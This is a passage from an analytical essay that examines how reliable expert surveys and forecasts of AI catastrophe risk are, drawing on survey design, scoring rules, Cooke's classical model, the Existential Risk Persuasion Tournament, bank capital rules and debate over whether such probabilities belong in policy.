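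The survey also offers some evidence on partition dependence. Every respondent divided 100% among five possible effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, a smaller share than for any of the three direct questions. A strong pull towards an even split, with 20% for each option, should have made these answers higher than those to the direct questions. A respondent who reports 5% with five options cannot have given the even split a weight of more than a quarter. This isn't a direct test, because the outcomes differ from the MIT survey's and one of AI Impacts' options was for extremely good effects, but it makes a weight of 50% look unlikely for the typical expert.

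The units people answer in can matter far more. In a public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in *X*". The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so either the units or the examples could have caused the difference. AI specialists are more used to probabilities than the public, but few have practice with very small ones, and 1% can feel like the smallest reasonable answer on a percentage scale.

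Other surveys collect answers in words instead of numbers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, gives the results of an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 30% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. "Plausible" has no agreed numerical value. One researcher might use it for a 2% chance and another for 40%, so the result can't be compared with a 10% threshold.

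How reporters group answers can also change the impression readers get. Playtech's headline says that almost 40% of the researchers want to slow the development of advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, says that more than half favour slowing or stopping development.

The phrase "AI risk" has no fixed meaning. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls economists, and Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), which discusses one of these polls, is mainly about overvalued shares, circular financing and about $800 billion of investment by the largest cloud companies. A crash in AI shares could easily cost investors more than $100 billion, but none of the MIT survey's 24 categories covers one. An official who compared the two results because both concern "AI risk"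 would be comparing answers to unrelated questions.

### Who answers

People who volunteer for a survey about AI's dangers may be unusually worried about them. This is hard to check for 109 of the MIT survey's 272 experts (40%), who came through professional networks and a public form, because nobody can count how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

AI Impacts has faced the same criticism and answered it in detail. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If researchers like him refuse and worried researchers accept, the results will exaggerate the field's concern.

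AI Impacts replies that it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and paid those who responded. About 15% of them took the survey. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions on extinction. Half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before they were asked about extinction.

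A small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high. Even at 10%, the effect would be small. If 10% of the roughly 17,000 non-respondents had given answers below everyone else's, and the rest had answered like the respondents, the new median would be at about the 45th percentile of the original answers. AI Impacts reports that the answer at that percentile is still 5%.

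Its best evidence comes from respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. Their median was also 5%, so people with a long-standing interest in AI risk can't be the reason for the result. This supports the choice of sample but weakens the case for treating the answers as expert judgment. If people who have barely considered a question give the same figure as those who have studied it, 5% may just be a number people choose for something unlikely but worrying.

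Response rates can also differ by traits other than worry, which can bias a survey's risk estimate up or down. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, but their median estimates of extinction risk were higher.

A survey with more respondents isn't necessarily more representative. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most of them are not concerned about an existential threat. AI Impacts criticises what appears to be the same survey for its 4% response rate and for not reporting any attempt to measure the resulting bias. Both surveys drew on AI researchers, yet their headline findings point in opposite directions.

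Surveying a different community can have a larger effect. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security, most of them leaders or researchers in that field, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the usual median among AI Impacts' respondents. The attendees may know more about the arguments, but many also chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing.

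Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But on LEAP's question about an event with at least 50 deaths, the superforecasters gave the higher probability, so replacing specialists with superforecasters would not lower every rating.

The MIT researchers cannot repeat AI Impacts' check on people who had thought little about the subject, because their survey admitted only people with substantial experience of AI risk. But they could compare the experts they invited with those who nominated themselves. If the two groups gave similar answers, self-nomination would be a less likely source of bias, though the invited experts also chose whether to respond. If the self-nominated group gave much higher answers, the ratings closest to 10% would be the most likely to change.

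## Whether the accuracy of the ratings can be checked

A better survey form and a more representative panel would give a clearer picture of what experts believe, but the experts could still be wrong. The usual way to check their accuracy is to compare forecasts with events. Weather forecasters issue thousands of probabilities a year and soon learn what happened. The AI survey's panel made one set of forecasts for 24 risks, and the five-year forecast period runs until September 2030.

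### What a score can detect

Forecasting researchers mostly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, and higher scores are better. The same forecast scores −0.11 if the event doesn't happen and −2.30 if it does. Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best average score by reporting the probability she believes is right.

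Overstating a small risk worsens a forecaster's score only slightly under either the Brier or the logarithmic rule. If an event has a 1% chance and she says 10%, her Brier score is on average 0.0081 worse than if she had said 1%. The average penalty is the same for saying 50% about an event with a 41% chance. The logarithmic score penalises the tenfold error more than four times as heavily as saying 50% instead of 41%, but luck still has a much larger effect on any single score.

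In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how many forecasts it can take to detect that a forecaster overstates small risks. Two forecasters, F and G, forecast different sets of events. Each knows the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G.

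The required numbers of forecasts are so large because G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly wrong on those. Her average logarithmic score is about 0.000025 worse than F's, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.5. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor give orders of magnitude, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.

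They conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". This is too strong, because the result depends on comparing overall averages on different questions. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the random variation cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. The two forecasts are identical on 99% of those questions, so an analyst could look only at the thousand or so where G said 1%. A large error can be detected with even fewer questions. If G's 1% forecasts were all for one-in-a-million events, 299 of them would almost certainly pass without an event. The chance of that would be less than 5% if 1% were right.

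Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the penalties are lopsided. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens, and she can never recover from it. They suggest that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind will therefore report a figure near the top of it. In a footnote they add that the best report is the mean of the range, which can be near the top. If she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%. For a single event, that mean is her probability, so the scoring rule hasn't led her to exaggerate.

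### Testing the 10% line

Checking a rating with a 10% threshold takes much less evidence than checking a forecast of 1%. If the risk is a steady 10% in each five-year period, the chance of seeing no event falls below 5% after 29 periods. The same number applies to independent forecasts of 10%. The table gives the figures for lower probabilities.

| Forecast probability | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
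| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The AI survey's 24 risks are fewer than 29, but several have probabilities well above 10%. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of risks that will produce a catastrophe. Each risk adds either 0 or 1 to the count, so its average contribution equals its probability, and these averages can be added even if the risks are related. Eighteen risks at 10% or more imply an expected count of at least 1.8 by September 2030. Using the published means for eight of them and 10% for the other ten raises the figure to about 2.4.

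The 18 risks are not independent. If they were, the chance of no catastrophe in five years would be at most 15%, or about 8% using the published means, and five years without one would be strong evidence against the panel's estimates. In the extreme case of dependence, where the other catastrophes happen only if dangerous capabilities also cause one, the chance of none would be 78.5%. The expected number of catastrophes would still be 2.4, because a small chance of many at once would balance the large chance of none.

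Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the panel's probabilities are right and that the true ones are a tenth as high. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, her confidence in the panel should fall from 50% to about 9% if the risks are independent, but only to about 45% if they are as correlated as possible. The right figure is probably somewhere between these two, but nobody has estimated it.

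Because the categories overlap, a single catastrophe could be counted more than once. One attack with a biological weapon, for example, could be counted as two catastrophes, which is close to the expected number. Whoever checks the forecasts would need a rule for such cases, preferably written before 2030.

The definitions of harm leave even more room for argument. Besides deaths and dollars, the catastrophic level that Saeri and colleagues used includes "global breakdown of truth and trust" and "systemic oppression at global scale". A strict judge might find that neither had happened even after a very bad five years. A lenient one might say that one of them had happened before the survey began. Either judge would also have to decide how much of the harm AI caused. With enough freedom on these points, a judge could reach a count of zero or five.

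People may also disagree about which forecast to test. The headline figures assume that nobody adds measures against AI risks. If governments do, the panel's other scenario applies. In that scenario, the expected number of catastrophes across all 24 risks is at least 1.6, and the chance of no catastrophe is at most 19% if the risks are independent. Real policy will probably fall between the two scenarios, and their predictions are too similar to distinguish in a single five-year period.

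The survey's lower harm levels would allow a better test. The experts spread their points over five levels, so every risk will end the period at some level, even if none reaches the top. If the panel put a combined 20% on "negligible" and "minor" for a group of risks and half of the group ended at those levels, its forecasts were probably too pessimistic. Some of the lower levels are easy to observe, such as losses between $1 million and $100 million. Independent judges would still have to assign the levels, but this would give 24 results to compare with the forecasts without waiting for a catastrophe.

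### Cooke's classical model

Another approach is to test the experts instead of the forecasts. Roger Cooke's classical model, first proposed in 1988, gives each expert a weight based on questions whose answers the analyst can check. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the method, which has six steps:

1. The analyst writes seed questions about the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or will learn them during the study.
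2. For each seed question and each question of real interest, every expert gives a median and a 90% range. In other words, she names the values she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.
3. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each interval and calculates how likely a mismatch at least that large would be if the expert's probabilities were right. The result, between 0 and 1, is her calibration score, which Colson and Cooke call statistical accuracy.
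4. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. She multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. She chooses the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions.
6. She averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten questions should expect one true answer to fall outside them. If three do, bad luck is still a reasonable explanation, since a well-calibrated expert would miss three or more 7% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. Calibration scores often differ between experts by factors of thousands, while information scores, which reward narrow ranges, differ by a factor of about three, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

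Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a study of species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes of North America. Nine experts estimated the value of fishing and other benefits with and without these species. The 13 seed questions covered figures such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which government agencies published after the interviews. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equally weighted average of all nine scored 0.04, while an average using Cooke's weights scored 0.93 and included only two of the experts. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

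Poor calibration is common among experts. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, the usual level for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. Experts also can't reliably identify which of their colleagues will perform well. Reviews of several panels found that experts' ratings of each other correlated with experience and publications but not with performance on the seed questions.

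### Does the weighting work on new questions?

Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies, but this is weak evidence because the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison, and adds that the comparison measured success by Cooke's own score. The ideal test would use the questions of real interest, but analysts rarely learn the answers to those.

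Colson and Cooke (2017) used the next best test in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. For every possible 80/20 split of the seed questions, they set the weights with the 80% and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that strong would be about one in a thousand.

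Earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke reply that removing single questions is unfair to the method. For example, if a coin has landed heads and tails equally often, an expert who gives heads 80% and another who gives it 20% deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, a simplified version of the weighting gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for tails falls from 50% to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the tail she removed.

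In the larger test, a study with ten seed questions left only two for checking the weights in each split, and in one of the 33 studies performance weights did worse than equal weights however the analysts divided the questions. A more important limit for threshold ratings is that performance weights outperformed equal weights mainly by giving narrower ranges. On questions that had not been used to set the weights, their information score was about twice as high as that of equal weights, but their calibration was only about three-quarters as good. That trade may be acceptable to someone who wants a tight estimate, but anyone deciding whether a whole range lies above 10% should be more cautious, because a range that is too narrow can fall entirely on the wrong side of 10%.

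Calibration scores can also mislead when seed questions are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If one unexpected event moves all the answers together, it can make an expert fail many questions. In Calleo's simulations, the standard method rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, the main estimates implied that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

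Seed questions about AI would be especially prone to this. An analyst could ask for next year's cybercrime losses, the scores of the best models on several tests and the electricity use of data centres, but all of these partly depend on how fast AI improves. An expert who misjudged that pace would get most of the answers wrong, and one who guessed it correctly would look skilled in all of these areas.

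Whether skill on such questions would carry over to catastrophes is a matter of judgment. Colson and Cooke say that seed questions should closely resemble the questions of interest and should not test general knowledge, such as the population of Venice, which experts know no better than anyone else. They consider expert judgment best suited to quantities that someone could measure in principle, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. They also cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on human behaviour.

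By that standard, the AI survey's risks differ widely. Cyberattacks and fraud leave records every year, and an expert who forecasts next year's losses well probably knows something useful about larger attacks. No comparable record exists for power centralization or misalignment. Accurate forecasts of AI benchmark results would show that an expert understands how capable the models will be, but not how people or governments will respond to them. Seed questions could still help identify overconfident experts. If an expert's 90% ranges contain only half of next year's figures, there is little reason to trust her estimate of a rarer event.

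### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast both ordinary events and human extinction. The tournament covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked through four stages over four months, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

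The organisers could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to reward participants, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. In theory, a careful forecaster who expects others to be careful will do best by looking for the truth. Researchers had found that the method worked about as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts of the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works where there is little evidence to find, and they warn that forecasters in future tournaments may start from the published medians.

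The AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of argument. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters were at 1% or below. With a threshold of 1%, whether the risk was rated "high" would therefore depend on which group's median the organisers used.

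By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of all the participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

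Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The questions covered three benchmarks (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for understanding long texts) and when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
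| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would give the full set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts would. That would be a good reason to prefer the experts on AI. But all four may reflect one surprise, the speed of progress in language models. If the Olympiad result could not have happened without the other three, the ratio falls to less than four.

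The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change.

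The organisers hoped short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' views on the risks by 2100, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were close to zero. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore give little reason to raise or lower the risk estimate. With only 38 questions, many about slow trends or unlikely events, the organisers could have missed a modest relationship.

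Someone who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Faster progress gives people less time to prepare, but a forecaster can accept that models will be more capable and still think extinction very unlikely. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, the same year as the AI survey's forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover research spending and employment. The answers will give more evidence of how well each group anticipates AI's effects, but still won't show whether its extinction forecasts are accurate.

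### Bank capital at 99.9% confidence

Bank regulators have tried to base legal requirements on estimates of very rare losses. In 2004, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the Advanced Measurement Approach. It let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence.

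In terms of the general rule for ratings, the bank set *p* at 0.1% and *T* at one year, then calculated the loss *x* that it had a 0.1% chance of exceeding. The 99.9% is therefore the estimated chance that the loss would not exceed *x*, not a measure of how sure the bank was of its estimate. Even a very uncertain estimate could be reported "at 99.9% confidence".

Few banks had enough records of huge losses to calculate *x* directly. They combined their own losses with those of other banks and with scenarios, in which staff judged how often a severe event might happen and what it would cost. Small differences in those judgments could greatly change how much a bank had to hold. Suppose a bank's experts describe a $2 billion fraud, and the bank's other losses never exceed $500 million a year. If they think the fraud will happen once in 800 years, its yearly chance is 0.125%, and the bank must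 hold at least $2 billion. If they think it will happen once in 1,250 years, the chance is 0.08%, and $500 million is enough. No bank has records that could show which estimate is right, and the lower one lets the bank hold at least $1.5 billion less.

Checking the capital figure against losses is just as hard. To show at the usual 5% level that the true yearly chance of a larger loss is below 0.1%, regulators would need 2,995 independent years without one. They could pool data from 100 banks over 30 years, but a financial crisis can bring lawsuits against many banks at once, so their losses are not independent. A serious underestimate would show up sooner, because losses that should happen once in a thousand years would keep happening.

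In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the models on the grounds that the approach was too complex and banks modelled their risks in too many different ways. This made the results hard to compare and had weakened confidence in the capital ratios that investors and supervisors use to judge whether a bank is sound. The Committee did not say that it had tested the 99.9% figures and found them wrong. Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, blames regulators as well as banks for the modelling approach's failure.

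The replacement is a single formula that uses a bank's financial statements and its past losses. Its results are easier to compare across banks, but *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) argues that the proposed formula is unstable and responds poorly to differences in risk. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, a trade report, describes plans for banks to keep using their own models under "Pillar 2" of the Basel rules, in which supervisors review each bank's own assessment of the risks that the standard formula misses.

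## The argument that probabilities without base rates should not guide policy

Banks had some years of recorded losses to put into their models. Nobody has such a record for human extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in July 2024, they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Listeners would ask for the evidence, because a number carries no authority by itself. The argument runs as follows:

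1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by showing a good record on other forecasts.
2. None of these works for human extinction caused by AI.
3. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine.
4. Governments should therefore not use these probabilities to set policy, least of all to restrict AI development.

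Narayanan and Kapoor say the existing estimates of AI extinction risk lack support, but accept that this could change. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

### From extinction to a $100 billion loss

Extinction is far more extreme than the outcomes in the AI survey, which counts a $100 billion loss within five years as a catastrophe. Losses of that size have precedents, and anyone can check a five-year forecast in 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about undetectable overestimates of risks far below 1%, but a few dozen independent forecasts are enough to test a figure of 10%. They also favour forecasting AI's economic effects, which are not unique events, and they think a government has less need to satisfy every reasonable critic if it is only preparing for economic disruption.

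But the survey's catastrophic level also includes a million deaths and global democratic collapse, which are much harder to compare with anything in the past. One of the critics' complaints also applies to harm of any size. They call surveying researchers and publishing only the combined figures "misinformative", because policymakers can't see the evidence behind those figures.

By the autumn of 2026, newspapers were regularly using the term "p(doom)", which means a person's probability that AI will cause a disaster such as human extinction. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor responded by reissuing their essay with "still" added to the title. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform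 policy*, they write that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024 and don't come from a validated model or method.

Narayanan and Kapoor think numerical forecasts are good in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept expected-loss calculations for biological risks but reject them for AI extinction. Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to the AI survey's 17% figure for misalignment than to a forecast of cybercrime losses.

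### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, but would still be accurate enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to forecast because it is less clear which past events are comparable. In 2015, forecasters wondering whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

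Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change depending on which class is used. Treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem, since a person forming the belief still has to decide which similarities matter. Some philosophers respond that a probability is always relative to a class or a body of information, so an event has no single correct probability. Even if they are right, an official making a decision must still choose which probability to use.

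Since car insurance has the same problem, the lack of a uniquely correct class can't be what disqualifies an estimate. What matters is how far the answer moves between classes that a reasonable person might choose. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, measured this for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. He collected dozens of frequencies from several classes of event and converted many of them into 50-year risks. Some of the results were:

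| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a new and far more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Depending on how he combined the classes, the average chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of more than 1,000 times. Even the highest figure, spread uniformly over 50 years, is only about 1.8% in each five-year period.

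The estimates also depend on choices made within a reference class. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the raw frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard starting assumption under which, after *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven inventions would give 6.25% and 81 would give 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range, so the result depends on how many inventions someone considers threatening. Another common assumption uses 1/(*n* + 2), which would give 11% and 1.2%, so with seven inventions the choice of starting assumption determines whether the estimate is above 10%.

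Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and presents it as a starting point. He argues that it shows which comparisons a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who expects extinction is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals, and a critic can then ask whether AI systems resemble humans in the relevant ways. This is useful, but a range this wide cannot show that a risk is above a particular threshold.

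*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that forecasts should start there, so the lack of precedents favours a low estimate. But a forecaster who starts at exactly zero can never raise that estimate, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the new evidence.

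### Theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global famine, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as energy rises, and can extend that relationship to larger impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computation a human-level system would need, often based on comparisons with the brain. They don't cover whether people would lose control of such a system.

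A model can also make a guess look like a finding. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) recalls that *The Population Bomb* predicted the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and that charts from the computer simulation World3 later supported similar fears. He calls the effect "illusory objectivity". His examples are a reason for caution about untested models, but they don't prove that social risks can't be modeled.

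Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, add that a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and more research could show this. The asteroid 2024 YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but its course was already set, and further measurements showed that it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold and more observation would do little to reduce it.

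Yet the 2% estimate was useful, even though it later changed. It had passed the 1% level at which an international network of observatories issues a warning, and astronomers gave the asteroid more telescope time. A speculative risk can therefore deserve a probability and a response. Astronomers could defend the 2% because other teams could recalculate the orbit from the same observations, but the AI survey has no equivalent calculation.

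### Betting odds and a forecaster's record

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed an account of probability that requires neither past cases nor a theory of the event. A person's probability is the price at which she would bet. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and its absence a 95% chance. She should be willing to pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens and $95 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whatever happens. Probabilities that rule out such guaranteed losses are called coherent. The argument is that people have to act under uncertainty, so they should have coherent probabilities even for events without precedent.

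Checking whether probabilities are coherent can expose mistakes. Hickman (2024), who was then working for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. In one of her examples, a sceptic gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The sceptic would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which she considers 1% likely. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate for all routes to catastrophe combined. The error in the example supports Hickman's case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

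Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. One forecaster can give a catastrophe a 0.001% chance and its absence 99.999%, while another gives them 40% and 60%. Both are coherent, because no set of bets at either forecaster's odds would guarantee that forecaster a loss. To choose between their estimates, a government needs evidence about the world or about the forecasters.

Hickman's example of useful forecasting is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion before 2023 a 34% chance. The figure was 45% on 28 January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Although no reference class had settled how likely an invasion was, the forecasts moved in the right direction as evidence arrived, and readers could follow them more easily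 than a series of conflicting articles.

One successful forecast, chosen after the event, is weak evidence of skill. Russia had also seized Ukrainian territory in 2014, and satellite images showed the troops at the border. The example shows that people can forecast an event without an agreed reference class when informative evidence keeps arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such evidence keeps arriving for human extinction from AI, and note that few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed their minds.

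They are similarly doubtful about relying on a forecaster's record. A good record of predicting elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land next year. They are right about this, but they also say that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer superforecasters to AI experts, because specialists tend to forecast worse. Recent results don't support this preference on questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, as they had in the tournament, but also underestimated it.

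### Reasons that other people can inspect

Narayanan and Kapoor base their demand for justification on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For instance, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would burden companies and users who had done nothing wrong. Those people could fairly ask why, and telling them that the experts' average was 21% would give them no reasoning to examine.

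The principle doesn't rule out all expert judgment. At Yucca Mountain, the volcanologists' probabilities were subjective, but each expert had recorded the assumptions behind them and the weight given to each. A critic could reject an assumption and calculate how the answer changed. The AI survey's organisers published some of the experts' comments, but these aren't enough to recalculate the mean estimates. If a reader shows that one popular argument is mistaken, nobody can work out how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities depended on it.

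Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament's organisers for publishing forecasters' arguments at length, but found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI system cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone. Readers who see this reasoning can discount the forecast, which they couldn't do if the organisers had published only the number.

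How much support a figure needs depends on what someone uses it to prove. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Most of the respondents were academics, and Alexander uses the result to argue that AI companies did not invent the concern to sell their products. A survey of opinion is suitable evidence for that claim, but much weaker evidence that the chance really is 10%.

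The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the spread of estimates to mean that "we are clueless", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). This goes a little too far, because some experts can be right even when they disagree widely. But an outsider who can't inspect their reasons can't tell which ones are.

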